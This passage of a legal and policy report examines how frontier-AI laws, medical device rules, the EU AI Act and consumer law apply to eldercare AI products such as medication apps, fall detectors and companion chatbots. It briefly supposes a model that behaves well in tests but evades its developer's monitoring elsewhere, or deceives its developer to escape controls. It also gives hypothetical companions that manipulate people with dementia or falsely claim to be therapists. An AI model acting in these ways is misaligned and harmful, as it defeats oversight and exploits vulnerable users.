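Researchers have since tested newer models, though mostly on prepared questions. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* compared GPT-5.5 with two competing models on patients' questions about breathing problems. GPT-5.5 did best, but all three sometimes understated the urgency and made major safety errors, particularly in acute cases. *Large language models for late-life depression* used GPT-5.5 Instant, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Seed2.0 Pro, and excluded any model released after 1 July 2026. Neither design can show whether an anxious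 user would supply the right facts or follow correct advice.

A model could make up for some of this by asking better questions. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) calls the distance between what a patient first says and a well-formed medical question the "preformulation gap". Doctors close it by taking a history. In a classic study of 80 new outpatients, the diagnosis doctors made after reading the referral letter and taking the history matched the final diagnosis in 66 cases. The 2026 paper tests whether models ask the key questions before answering. An app maker can also check this, and can partly fix it through the instructions it gives the model.

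### Language models and medicines

Tests on doses are more directly relevant to the medication app. *Can I Take Another Dose?* (Kousar, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models, the newest being GPT-5.6-terra, on 230 questions about paracetamol and ibuprofen, most of them from Reddit. The correct answer to each question was yes, no, or that essential information was missing, such as the time of the last dose.

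The models answered between 44.8% and 62.2% of questions correctly, while a program that always answered "no" would have scored 49.6%. They approved between 14.0% and 60.5% of the doses that the label prohibited. GPT-4o-mini, for example, approved 2,000 mg of paracetamol twice a day because the total matched the general daily maximum of 4,000 mg, even though the single-dose limit was 1,000 mg. GPT-5.6-terra approved 17 of the 114 prohibited doses. It was the best at identifying missing information, but it answered with a plain "no" for fewer than half of the doses it should have rejected.

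The app sends drug labels along with each question, and Kousar and colleagues tested a similar setup. Adding label facts made all eight models more accurate. GPT-5.6-terra's accuracy rose from 54.8% to 67.0%, but it still approved prohibited doses at the same rate and became worse at detecting missing information. With a checklist reminding the models to consider timing and earlier doses, GPT-5.4-mini approved no prohibited doses, but its accuracy fell to 30.9%, lower than if it had answered yes to every question, so an app built that way would be safe in a narrow sense but nearly useless.

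The benchmark is strict because it follows American product labels. The American label for one common paracetamol product sets a daily limit of 3,000 mg, while British packs allow 4,000 mg, so a few of the "wrong" answers might be acceptable advice elsewhere. The test is also harder than the task an app would need to perform. Kousar and colleagues' simple rule-based checker could process only 16.5% of the questions because it had to extract doses and times from free text. An app that keeps a log of doses could do the arithmetic in ordinary code and leave only the explanation to the model.

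Older people's prescriptions are much more complicated than one painkiller. Normand, Borsi and colleagues (2025), in *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care*, gave real patient records to gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that OpenAI released in August 2025. A clinician then checked its reviews of 277 patients. The model flagged all 206 patients who had a medication problem and wrongly flagged 12 of the other 71. But it got both the problems and what to do about them completely right for only 46.9% of patients.

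Lack of drug knowledge caused 14% of the failures. More often, the model misjudged the situation. For example, it recommended restarting four kinds of heart medicine for a frail 80-year-old who had stopped them nine months earlier, although her treatment goals had probably changed. It also mistook a deliberate combination of two tablet strengths for a duplicate prescription. It scored lower for older patients and those on many medicines, who are the most likely users of an eldercare product. The clinician judged that if someone had followed the advice without checking, over 90% of the failures would have caused mild harm or none, and one could have caused severe harm.

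Normand and colleagues probably overestimate the model's accuracy, since the clinician saw its answers before judging the case. But the records contained no free-text notes, which might have explained some of the things it got wrong. The researchers also tested other open-weight models but no proprietary ones. Google's MedGemma, which has extra medical training, did somewhat better than the ordinary Gemma model but much worse than gpt-oss-120b, so the companion's maker can't assume that fine-tuning on medical text will make a weaker model good at this.

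A German study found the same decline in harder cases. In *AI Chatbot Answers for Drug Dosing Adjustments According to Renal Function*, Barbonus, Sultzer and Bertsche (2026) asked four chatbots whether 100 geriatric patients, who took 11 medicines on average, needed different doses because of their kidney function. For most of the chatbots, answer quality fell as kidney function worsened, which is when a wrong dose is most dangerous. The study appeared in June 2026, but the chatbots had answered in October 2024, so some of these errors have surely disappeared. The delay is also a problem for regulators, because published evidence nearly always concerns a model that the app no longer uses.

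Trials in ordinary care provide stronger evidence than any of these tests. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* reports a trial at 16 Kenyan clinics, where 103 clinical officers treated 9,691 patients with or without a language model's help. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the group with the model and 2.0% in the group without it, a difference that was not significant after statistical adjustment. The reviewers attributed no serious harm to the model. The trial tested a whole system used by trained staff, so it supports only that system, not the same model in an app for patients.

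### Simulated falls and real ones

Fall detectors have a similar problem that long predates language models. Makers need recordings of falls to train a detector, and the easiest way to get them is to ask healthy volunteers to drop onto a mattress. An 85-year-old may instead slide slowly down a wall or crumple while holding a walking frame.

*Evaluation of Accelerometer-Based Fall Detection Algorithms on Real-World Falls* (Bagalà, Becker and colleagues, 2012) tested published methods on recordings of real falls. The best method caught 83% of the falls and raised about five false alarms a day, according to *Validation of accuracy of SVM-based fall detection system*, a later study that trained a detector on more realistic laboratory falls. That detector caught eight of ten real falls, with between one and four false alarms a day. With so few falls, the result is compatible with a true detection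 rate anywhere from about 44% to 97%. *Methods for the Real-World Evaluation of Fall Detection Technology* (Broadley, Klenk and colleagues, 2018) took it as established that detectors developed on simulated falls perform poorly on real data, and reviewed the methods of 22 real-world evaluations to propose better ones.

Fall detectors still perform worse in real use than in testing. Yasmin, Mahmud and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Real-World Fall Detection Using Commodity Devices*, report a notable drop in performance when a model trained on stored recordings runs on live data from a watch or phone. Soft falls are especially difficult to detect. They tried to narrow the gap by adding a gyroscope and a second sensor at the hip, but many people won't wear two devices. In the dementia studies that Khanna and colleagues reviewed, wearable detectors scored between 95% and 100% on simulated falls,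 but most of the people tested were healthy volunteers. Senecta's 2026 trial took place in an occupied room but also relied on staged falls.

The main obstacle to testing on real falls is that they are rare. If a resident falls twice a year, a maker that wants data on 100 real falls has to follow 50 residents for a year, with cameras or reliable witnesses to establish what happened. A maker of a class IIa device might have to explain to a notified body why it didn't do this, but the maker of an ordinary safety wristband can advertise its laboratory results without any regulator checking them first.

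### Changing an approved product

Test results apply to one version of a product. Frontier laws deal with changes mainly through disclosure. A developer that substantially modifies a frontier model must publish a new transparency report, but can release the new version the same day. Device law can require the maker to wait before releasing a changed product.

In the United States, the maker of a device with 510(k) clearance needs a new clearance before it makes a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Frequent retraining would be impractical under that rule alone. In December 2022 Congress therefore allowed the FDA to approve a predetermined change control plan along with the device. The plan has three parts:

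- a description of the changes the maker intends to make;
- a protocol for developing, testing and releasing them, with the results each change must achieve;
- an assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes, separately and together.

Suppose a wristband that detects dangerous heart rhythms is a class II device, and its maker wants to retrain the classifier twice a year on new recordings. The plan could specify the test set, require the new version to miss no more events than the old one, and describe how the maker will withdraw a version that performs poorly. Updates that meet these conditions don't need another submission. The plan doesn't cover an update that fails the test or one that adds seizure detection.

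The plan suits this wristband because its maker trains the model. A plan is harder to write for a medication app that calculates doses with a model rented from a supplier. The FDA expects the changes to be specific enough to test. The app's maker could name the test questions and pass marks in advance, but it couldn't describe how the supplier's next model will differ from the current one. The FDA might accept a plan that relies mainly on the tests, though a maker should ask before building its business on that.

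The AI Act has a comparable rule for high-risk systems. A change after sale is a "substantial modification" if the provider did not plan it in the original conformity assessment and it either affects compliance with the Act or alters the intended purpose. The system then needs a new assessment. In joint answers with the EU's AI Board, the group of national device regulators (MDCG, 2025) explains that a planned change isn't a substantial modification if the maker clearly specified it and the original assessment covered it. Nor is it a change to the certified device under the MDR.

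The group's answer and the Act's rule on predetermined changes both refer to systems that continue to learn after sale. The medication app's model does not learn from its users. But the definition of a substantial modification excludes planned changes without mentioning learning, so the app's maker can reasonably argue that a planned switch of model could also qualify if it specifies the switch clearly. Under the MDR's own test for changes outside a plan, the maker needs its notified body's approval if the change could affect the device's safety or performance. MDCG notes that "substantial modification" is a separate concept under the AI Act, so a maker may have to apply both tests to the same update.

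### When the supplier changes or retires the model

An API supplier can change the model inside an approved product without asking the product's maker. Many suppliers offer dated versions that stay fixed, alongside a general name that always points to the latest version. The maker of a medical app should use a dated version so that the model doesn't change unexpectedly. The app's behavior may still change, because the supplier can adjust the filters around the model without changing its weights. For example, if a developer tightened its chemical-weapons filter to reduce a severe risk, as frontier laws encourage, the app might stop answering questions about a dementia patch.

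Developers eventually retire dated versions of their models. Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model, and in 2025 it gave users of Claude 3.5 Sonnet about two and a half months. OpenAI gave three months' notice for the preview of GPT-4.5 in 2025, but a full year for GPT-4-32k. In its 2025 policy for Bedrock, a service that rents out several developers' models, Amazon promised at least six months' notice. Notice can be much shorter for preview versions. Google's policy for previews in the Gemini API has allowed as little as two weeks.

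These periods are short for a regulated product. The FDA aims to decide on a 510(k) application within 90 days, not counting the time it waits for the maker's answers. A maker given 60 days' notice would lose its model a month before that target date even if it applied on the first day. In practice, it would first have to choose a replacement, rerun its tests and rewrite its instructions to the model. The newer model may also be worse at the job, as Senecta's fall tests showed. A European maker needs time for its notified body's review, which may take longer than the FDA's.

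The app's maker can reduce the risk by negotiating a longer notice period or by having a second model assessed together with the first. The cheapest precaution is a reduced mode that relies on reminders and label text, so that users lose some features at the supplier's deadline but don't miss a dose.

The companion's maker holds its own copy of the weights, so it can keep an old version running indefinitely. It must then maintain that version itself and decide when the version's errors are no longer acceptable by current standards. The fall detector's maker also controls every update to its software, but the operating system on the wearer's phone may still change.

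### Who must report, and how fast

Reporting duties differ most in what triggers them. The three state laws require a frontier developer to report a "critical safety incident". This covers deaths and injuries from loss of control or from tampering with a model's weights, and harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. Even if no one is injured, it also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape controls, provided this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

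The AI Act uses the term "serious incident" for both models and high-risk systems. The term includes deaths, serious harm to health, serious damage to property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights. Device law in the EU and the US also covers some events in which nobody was hurt but somebody could have been.

| Law | Who reports | Main triggers | Deadline |
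|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Frontier developer | Critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
| New York RAISE Act | Frontier developer | Practically the same | 72 hours |
| Illinois SB 315 | Frontier developer | Practically the same | Prudent to plan for New York's 72 hours |
| AI Act, Article 55 | Provider of a GPAI model with systemic risk | Serious incident | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the code of practice |
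| AI Act, Article 73 | Provider of a high-risk system | Serious incident; for medical devices, only breaches of fundamental rights | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for widespread breaches or disrupted infrastructure |
| EU MDR, Article 87 | Device manufacturer | Incident that led, or might have led, to death or serious deterioration of health | 15 days; 10 for a death or unanticipated serious deterioration; 2 for a serious public health threat |
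| FDA, 21 CFR Part 803 | Device manufacturer | Death, serious injury, or a malfunction likely to cause either if it happened again | 30 days; 5 working days if urgent action is needed |
| FDA, 21 CFR Part 803 | Hospitals and nursing homes | Death or serious injury | 10 working days |

Illinois copied several of New York's clauses almost word for word, so a developer would be wise to prepare for the shorter deadline there. Under Article 55 of the EU AI Act, the code of practice for general-purpose AI models sets time limits that depend on the harm: two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious security breach, ten for a death and 15 for serious harm to health. A developer that hasn't signed the code has only the Act's general wording to go by.

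Most of these periods begin when the company learns of the event, or of facts that suggest it. For a company with no channel for complaints, the period may therefore never begin, although device makers have a separate duty to collect information about their devices in use. The AI Act will also require organisations that use high-risk systems to tell the provider about serious incidents. MDCG adds that makers will have to monitor interactions with other AI systems where relevant. One example would be an AI companion that receives a wristband's alarm and classifies it as not urgent.

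### A missed fall

A woman living alone falls in her bathroom at night. Her wristband raises no alarm, a neighbour finds her the next afternoon, and she dies in hospital.

The state frontier laws and Article 55 don't apply because the wristband contains no frontier model. Article 73 very probably doesn't apply either, because the wristband isn't high-risk. If the maker sold it as an ordinary safety product, device law doesn't apply, and none of the laws in the table requires anyone to report that a woman died after the wristband failed. Any duty to report her death would have to come from general product-safety law.

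If the maker instead marketed the wristband in the EU as a medical device for people whose epilepsy causes falls, it would have ten days to report the death. In the United States, the maker of a regulated fall detector would have 30 days. If the woman had lived in a nursing home, the home would also have to report the death to the FDA and the maker within ten working days. An assisted-living residence generally isn't a nursing home, so it may have no such duty.

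The maker might argue that a missed fall is expected performance, not a malfunction, if its instructions give the wristband's detection rate as nine falls in ten. That argument is weak in the United States, because a maker must report a death to which its device may have contributed, including through a failure or poor design. It is slightly stronger in the EU, where an "incident" normally involves a malfunction, a decline in performance or inadequate information. Few makers would want to defend that position after a death, and reporting is not an admission of fault.

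Suppose instead that a camera system had sent a clip of the fall to a large model, which answered that nobody had fallen. The state laws still wouldn't apply, because a wrong answer isn't loss of control. But if the model were in the EU's systemic-risk tier, its supplier might have to report the death under Article 55, within ten days if it had signed the code. The supplier would first have to learn of the death, but it sees only a short clip and the model's answer. Unless the camera system is high-risk or a contract requires it, there may be no duty on anyone to tell the supplier that the person died.

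Even a careful incident report can be wrong about why someone fell. In a long-term care study that Khanna and colleagues describe, staff reports agreed with video on the cause of the imbalance in only 45.5% of cases. A manufacturer that wants to learn from missed falls therefore needs the sensor data from the time of the fall as well as the incident report.

### A wrong dose

A man asks the medication app about his blood thinner, and it tells him to take twice the prescribed dose. He bleeds badly, needs a transfusion and recovers. The maker had meant the app to refer such questions to a pharmacist.

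| Law | Duty | For whom |
|---|---|---|
| State frontier laws | None | Nobody |
| AI Act, Article 55 | Possible report, within 15 days under the code | Supplier of a systemic-risk model |
| AI Act, Article 73 | None for the injury, because device law covers it | Nobody |
| EU MDR | Report within 10 days if the harm was unanticipated, otherwise 15 | App maker |
| FDA device reporting | Report within 30 days if the app is a regulated device | App maker |

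The duty to report is fairly clear in Europe, because an app that checks a user's own medicines is normally a device. In the US, it depends on which features the maker offered. If the maker advertised dosing, the app is a regulated device and the maker has to report. If the maker offered only reminders and interaction information, the FDA doesn't intend to enforce the device rules for those functions. But the app went beyond those functions when it gave a dose, so the maker would be unwise to rely on that policy and not report.

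If a pharmacist notices the mistake before the man takes the tablets, the maker may still have to report it in the EU, because the error might have led to serious harm. The maker may also have to report it in the US if the app is a regulated device and the same malfunction would be likely to cause serious injury next time. Article 55 would probably not apply, because nobody was harmed. Reports of near misses are particularly valuable for a language model, because the same question may get a good answer the next day, and a maker that waits for injuries will learn about the weakness late.

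### What each approach misses

Device reporting starts with a problem affecting a patient, so it can miss a danger that has not yet reached one. If someone stole a model's weights, or if the model behaved well in tests but tried to evade its developer's monitoring elsewhere, an app maker testing it with 500 drug questions would have almost no chance of noticing. The developer might notice, and the frontier laws give it a reason to look and sometimes a duty to report. Either problem could affect every product built on the model, including the companion.

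Frontier rules focus on risks such as loss of control over general-purpose models, so they miss most of the harm that eldercare products are likely to do. A model can double a dose while under human control, and a fall detector that misses a fall may use only a small classifier. Medical device law covers such failures, even when they harm only one patient, if the product qualifies as a device.

Some failures could go undetected under both sets of rules. Suppose a supplier updates its model, and afterwards 40 different medication apps each give one person a dangerous dose. Each maker sees a single unexplained error. Makers whose apps are regulated devices report to authorities in different countries, and their reports identify the app but may not name the model inside it. The state laws don't require the supplier to report drug errors. In the EU, the cases could be connected under Article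 55 if the model is in the systemic-risk tier and the supplier hears about them. App makers can help by recording the exact model version with every answer and including it in any report. This takes very little work and would let an investigator see that the 40 errors had the same cause.

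## Rules for apps that are neither frontier models nor medical devices

Suppose that, to stay outside the stricter laws, the maker of the eldercare companion sells it for conversation and company, has it tell the family about changes in a resident's routine, and doesn't let it read emotions from her voice. The companion is then neither a medical device nor a high-risk AI system, and the same is usually true of a wristband that calls for help after any fall. Both makers must still follow consumer, privacy, product-safety and liability laws. Most of these laws are enforced through complaints, investigations and lawsuits, so they tend to matter only after somebody has been hurt or misled.

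### Exploiting age or disability

Article 5 of the EU AI Act lists practices that are illegal in any product. Article 5(1)(b) bans AI systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. It has applied since February 2025, and a breach can cost up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* set out four conditions, all of which a case must meet:

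1. A company sells, supplies or uses an AI system.
2. The system exploits one of the listed vulnerabilities.
3. The exploitation has the aim or the effect of materially distorting someone's behaviour.
4. That behaviour causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to that person or somebody else.

Suppose the companion's maker earns a commission on food supplements, and the software detects that a resident with early dementia agrees to almost anything late in the evening. If it starts recommending supplements at that hour and she spends €9,000 of her savings, the case probably meets all four conditions. The maker need not have intended this, because the effect is enough. The Commission gives similar examples, such as a system that steers older people towards expensive treatments or unnecessary insurance, and a care robot that forces them into activities against their will. It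 also accepts that a harm that is minor for most people can be significant for an older person.

Loneliness by itself is not on the list, because anyone can be lonely. If a companion app exploits the loneliness of a mentally sharp 80-year-old, the case has to be brought under Article 5(1)(a), which bans manipulative and deceptive techniques. That ban applies only if the technique also impairs her ability to make an informed decision. One of the Commission's examples is a companionship app that uses emotional cues to make people dependent on it, which can lead to harms as serious as suicidal behaviour.

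Everyday manipulation will rarely fall under either ban. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* concludes that both have a high threshold, with some very subjective elements. A companion that keeps a resident from going down to lunch by saying it will be sad if she hangs up would almost certainly stay below that threshold. If she skipped lunch for months and became malnourished, the harm would be significant, but somebody would have to notice it and trace it back to the conversations. The Future of Privacy Forum also notes that, under the guidelines, a system that misleads people by inventing facts is not prohibited if its provider has warned them that this can happen.

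### Telling residents that they are talking to AI

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50(1) of the AI Act has required providers to design interactive AI systems so that people know they are dealing with AI. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) list AI companions and robotic companion pets among the systems covered. An open-source licence doesn't exempt a provider from the rule. The rule probably doesn't cover the wristband, because it only collects motion data and doesn't converse with anybody.

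A provider can skip the notice if it would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person that they are dealing with AI. The companion's maker can't count on this exception, because the Commission would limit it to cases where an average member of the likely audience has almost no doubt about this, and it expects an audience that includes older people to be less aware. A robot cat that looks and behaves much like a real one needs a notice too.

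For most products, one prominent notice before the first conversation is enough. The Commission considers periodic reminders likely to be necessary where the users are older people, where the system gives health advice, or where people may become attached to it. The companion fits all three if residents ask it about their health. A line in the terms and conditions isn't enough, nor is calling the product an "assistant" or stating that it "uses LLMs". For a voice product, the maker could have the companion introduce itself as an AI each morning and again during long conversations.

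Dementia makes the duty to disclose harder to carry out well. The companion must also disclose that it is an AI whenever a user asks or the conversation suggests that she is confused about it. Suppose a resident with dementia believes she is talking to her late husband. The companion has to correct her, which may distress her, and half an hour later she may have forgotten and need correcting again. Under the guidelines, providers should consider age and disability when they word the notice, so the companion can answer gently, but it can't pretend to be her husband.

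Two further rules in Article 50 could affect the companion. Providers must mark generated text and speech in a form that software can detect. According to Faegre Drinker (2026), systems on sale before August had until 2 December 2026 to do this, and fines can reach €15 million or 3% of turnover. If the maker later adds emotion recognition, Article 50(3) requires the deployer to tell the people exposed to it. In a care home the deployer is the home, but a private flat usually has no deployer, so Article 50(3) doesn't require anyone to tell the resident.

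### Product safety and health data in the EU

The General Product Safety Regulation, which has applied since December 2024, requires consumer products to be safe even if no specialised law covers them. The manufacturer must analyse the product's risks before sale and keep the analysis on file. It must consider older people and people with disabilities where they are likely users, and any ability the product has to learn or make predictions. No authority approves the analysis. The regulation clearly covers a companion in a tabletop device, but it defines a product as an "item", and it is debatable whether that includes an app downloaded without hardware.

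The wristband is radio equipment with its own safety law, so the general regulation covers only the risks that law leaves out. The general regulation's duty to report accidents still applies. If a product causes a death or serious injury, the manufacturer must notify the national authority through an EU website without undue delay. This could cover the death of the woman whose wristband missed her fall in the bathroom. The duty extends to deaths associated with a product's use, and lying on the floor until the next afternoon may well have contributed to hers. Reporting would therefore be the safer course, although the manufacturer might argue that she was injured by the fall rather than the wristband.

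American law has a rough equivalent, which requires a manufacturer to tell the Consumer Product Safety Commission within 24 hours of learning of a defect that could create a substantial hazard.

Data-protection law affects the companion more from day to day. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives extra protection to health data, meaning any personal data that reveals something about a person's health. Courts read this definition broadly. In a 2024 case about the German pharmacy Lindenapotheke, the Court of Justice of the EU held that online orders for pharmacy-only medicines are health data even when the medicines need no prescription. A record of when a resident sleeps, how often she goes to the bathroom and what she says about her hip is surely health data too.

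The maker of a consumer app usually needs the user's explicit consent to process such data. A resident with moderate dementia may be unable to give it, and her daughter can consent for her only if national law or a court has given her that power. The maker must normally also carry out a data protection impact assessment before processing starts, because the app monitors vulnerable people with new technology. The maker does this assessment itself and consults the data protection authority only if a high risk remains.

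In February 2023, Italy's data-protection authority ordered Luka, the American company behind the companion chatbot Replika, to stop processing Italian users' data, citing risks to children and emotionally fragile people. In 2025 the authority fined Luka €5 million for lacking a proper legal basis for processing their data, giving users inadequate privacy information and failing to check their ages. The fine is of limited help to someone who became dependent on the chatbot or followed bad advice from it, because it was for how Luka handled data and age checks.

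### Claims under the new Product Liability Directive

An injured resident will soon have a much better claim for compensation in the EU. The new Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product, and holds manufacturers liable for harm from defective products whether or not they were careless. Compensation can cover psychological harm, according to Inside Privacy. The European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) changed the start date, so the directive applies to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026, not 9 December. A wristband placed on the market that November stays under the 1985 directive, which doesn't mention software.

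By September 2026, only three member states had finished writing the directive into national law, and twelve more had draft legislation, according to Baird (2026). A private person generally can't sue a company on the basis of a directive alone, so in a country that is late, she may have to rely on the old rules. Judges must still interpret those rules in line with the directive as far as they can.

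The claimant has to prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, taking into account the needs of its intended users. If the very purpose of a product is to prevent damage, a court must also consider any failure to fulfil that purpose, and this factor fits fall alarms closely. The wristband's maker could reply that nobody is entitled to expect perfect detection, especially if the leaflet gave an honest detection rate. The claimant would also have to show that earlier help would have prevented or reduced the damage.

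The claimant would rarely have the technical evidence, so the directive lets courts order the company to disclose it. If the company refuses, the court presumes a defect. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link if she shows that it is likely and the technology makes proof excessively difficult.

Suppose a resident describes chest pain, the companion tells her it is indigestion, and she has a heart attack that night. The companion's maker is liable if the companion was defective. The developer of the underlying model can also be liable, as a component manufacturer, if the model was defective and made the companion defective. If both were liable, each would owe the full amount, and the resident could choose whom to sue.

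The model developer has a good defence if the companion's design caused the fault. Her lawyers could test the original model with the same description of chest pain. If every response is "call an ambulance", the maker's fine-tuning or instructions probably caused the failure. If the responses also describe the pain as indigestion, the claim against the model's developer is much stronger. Open-source software supplied outside any business activity is exempt, so if the model qualifies, only the companion's maker would be liable. It is less clear whether a large company that publishes model weights as part of its commercial strategy can use that exemption.

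Both companies might also argue that bad advice is information and not a product. In 2021 the Court of Justice ruled against a reader of an Austrian newspaper who had left grated horseradish on her foot for hours because a health column mistakenly said "hours" instead of "minutes". The Court held that the wrong advice did not make the printed newspaper a defective product. The new directive also excludes mere information. But the companion's software produces the answer itself, while a newspaper only prints a columnist's words, and safe answers are a large part of what the companion's buyer pays for. The directive therefore probably covers the companion, though no court has decided this yet.

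A contract can't exclude this liability, as the law firm Reed Smith notes, so a disclaimer in the app's terms won't defeat the claim. Cuatrecasas' *New directive on liability for defective products* gives the time limits. The injured person has three years to sue once she knows, or should know, about the damage, the defect and who is responsible. Her rights normally expire ten years after the product went on the market, or up to 25 years after if the injury was slow to appear.

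The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damaged property and lost data. It doesn't cover purely financial loss, so the resident who spent €9,000 on supplements would have to rely on consumer or contract law.

### Deceptive claims and health data in the United States

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices under Section 5 of the FTC Act, but it doesn't license products. For a fall alarm, it would usually ask whether the maker had good evidence for its advertising claims when it made them. A maker that advertises "detects 98% of falls" based on tests of young volunteers falling onto mattresses could face FTC action if its buyers are in their eighties. That risk is much lower if the maker advertises no figure, even if its alarm works less well.

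The FTC brought a similar case in 2025 against Workado, which sold a tool for detecting AI-written text. Workado advertised 98% accuracy, but the FTC cited testing that found 53% accuracy on general text. The order required the company to have evidence for future claims but imposed no fine. Under Section 5, the FTC normally can't collect a civil penalty for a first offence.

The FTC's best-known case on alarms for older people was about sales calls, not whether the alarms worked. Worldwide Info Services, a Florida company, made recorded calls telling older people that a friend or relative had already bought them a medical alert system. The FTC and Florida's attorney general settled the case in 2014 with a judgment of nearly $23 million, which they suspended in exchange for the defendants' remaining assets.

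The FTC has stronger powers over health data. HIPAA binds health insurers, most health-care providers and the companies that handle patient data for them. It probably covers a companion's maker as a contractor if a nursing home provides the companion and feeds its reports into residents' care records, but it doesn't cover the maker if a daughter downloads the same companion for her mother.

The Health Breach Notification Rule fills part of this gap. It applies to electronic health records that people manage for themselves and can draw on more than one source, such as the user's own entries and a sensor. Since 2024 the rule has expressly covered apps that track medicines, sleep or mental health. The companion is probably covered because it combines sleep data with what the resident tells it. If somebody obtains the data without her authorisation, the maker must notify her within 60 days. If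 the breach affects 500 or more people, the maker must notify the FTC at the same time. A "breach" includes the company itself sharing the data without permission.

GoodRx, which offers discounts on prescription drugs, was the first company to pay a penalty under the rule. The FTC alleged that it had promised to protect users' health information, then shared details of their medicines and conditions with Facebook, Google and other companies for advertising. The FTC also alleged that in 2019 GoodRx compiled lists of people who had bought particular drugs, including blood-pressure medicines, and uploaded their contact details to Facebook to target them with advertisements. GoodRx settled in 2023 for $1.5 million, less than three cents for each of the roughly 55 million people who had used its services since 2017. It did not admit wrongdoing, but agreed never to share health data for advertising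 again.

Washington State's My Health My Data Act goes further. It requires a company to get consent before collecting more health data than its service needs, and separate consent before sharing that data. People can sue companies that violate the act.

### State laws on chatbots, clinicians and cameras

California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, covers chatbots that can meet a person's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations, such as eldercare companions. If a reasonable person could mistake the chatbot for a human, its maker must make clear that it is an AI. The maker must also have and publish a protocol that keeps the chatbot from encouraging suicide and refers people at risk to a crisis service. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

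*China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here's What It's Doing About Them* (Singer and Sheehan, 2026) mentions that California requires a reminder to take a break after three hours. That requirement covers only users the company knows are minors. New York's companion law, in force since November 2025, also covers older people, because it requires a notice to users of any age at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours afterwards. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day.

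California's AB 489, also in force since January 2026, prohibits AI products from implying that they hold a health-care licence or that a licensed person is giving the advice. The maker couldn't call its companion "Nurse Anna" in California. The law covers what the product says as well as its advertising, so the companion that told a grieving resident it was a therapist would probably break it. Illinois has prohibited AI from providing therapy since August 2025, with fines of up to $10,000 per violation. A companion that offers to treat a resident's depression is providing therapy, though one that listens to a sad resident may not be.

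Colorado's original AI Act would have put duties on makers and users of "high-risk" AI. On 14 May 2026 the governor signed SB 26-189, a narrower law that replaced it before that act took effect. *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act* (Levi and Ghaemmaghami, 2026) attributes the change to complaints from industry and the federal government. The new law applies when an automated tool materially influences a "consequential decision" about a consumer (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*, 2026). It takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit by Elon Musk's xAI delays it.

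Talking with a resident isn't a decision of that kind. If an assisted-living company used the companion's reports to refuse her a place, the law might apply. If it did, she could ask the company to correct wrong data and, in some cases, to have a person reconsider the decision. EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* objects that many of the companies likely to use such tools are exempt. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, so the resident couldn't sue under it.

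Texas, Illinois, Minnesota and several other states have laws on cameras in care homes. These laws typically let a resident or her representative install a camera in her room at her own expense, provided any roommate consents. In Illinois, if the roommate refuses, the home must try to offer one of them another room. Legislators wrote these laws mainly so that families could watch for neglect by staff. The laws are poorly suited to cameras that the home itself installs to detect falls, as Sage's customers do. Those cameras fall mostly under the home's contract with the resident and general privacy law, including the federal right to personal privacy in nursing homes that take Medicare or Medicaid. The camera laws usually don't cover radar sensors that record neither pictures nor sound.

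In a shared room, the companion's microphone also picks up the roommate, who never agreed to use it. California and several other states require everyone in a confidential conversation to consent to a recording, so the microphone could be a bigger legal problem than the companion's maker expects.

In most states an injured user can also bring an ordinary product-liability claim. The mother of a Florida teenager sued Character.AI and Google after he became attached to a Character.AI chatbot and killed himself. In May 2025 a federal judge refused to dismiss the main claims. She treated the app as a product for claims about its design, and let the mother argue that Google was liable as a component maker. Singer and Sheehan report that the parties later settled, so no court decided whether the app was defective or whether Google was liable.

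### China's rules on human-like AI

China has the most detailed rules for companion apps. Five government departments issued the final measures in April 2026, and they took effect on 15 July. They cover AI services that imitate a human personality and offer the public continuing emotional interaction. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) lists the services they exclude, including customer service and question-and-answer tools. The measures would therefore cover the companion but probably not the medication app.

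The government softened several provisions after consulting on a draft. Singer and Sheehan describe the draft, and City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026) is a complete Japanese translation of the final text.

| Subject | Draft, December 2025 | Final measures |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating a user's relatives | Banned for older users | Virtual relatives banned for minors only |
| Emergency contact or guardian | Required for minors and older users | Providers must require this information from users generally |
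| Clear signs of self-harm | A human takes over the conversation | The provider intervenes and alerts the contact |
| Training on users' conversations | Separate consent for all of them | Separate consent for sensitive personal information |

The first change is the most important for eldercare. In China, an AI companion may now speak to an elderly widow as her late husband or her absent son. The provider must still make clear that she is talking to an AI, and must not encourage dependence that damages her real relationships. The draft's ban would have been simpler to enforce, but it would have prohibited something some widows might want.

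The duties specific to older users are fairly general. Providers must guide them towards healthy use, display safety warnings prominently and respond promptly to their requests for help. A more practical rule requires providers to intervene and alert a user's emergency contact if the user is suffering a serious financial loss or is about to. This rule would give better protection than any American or European law described above to a resident who told the companion she was about to send her savings to a stranger.

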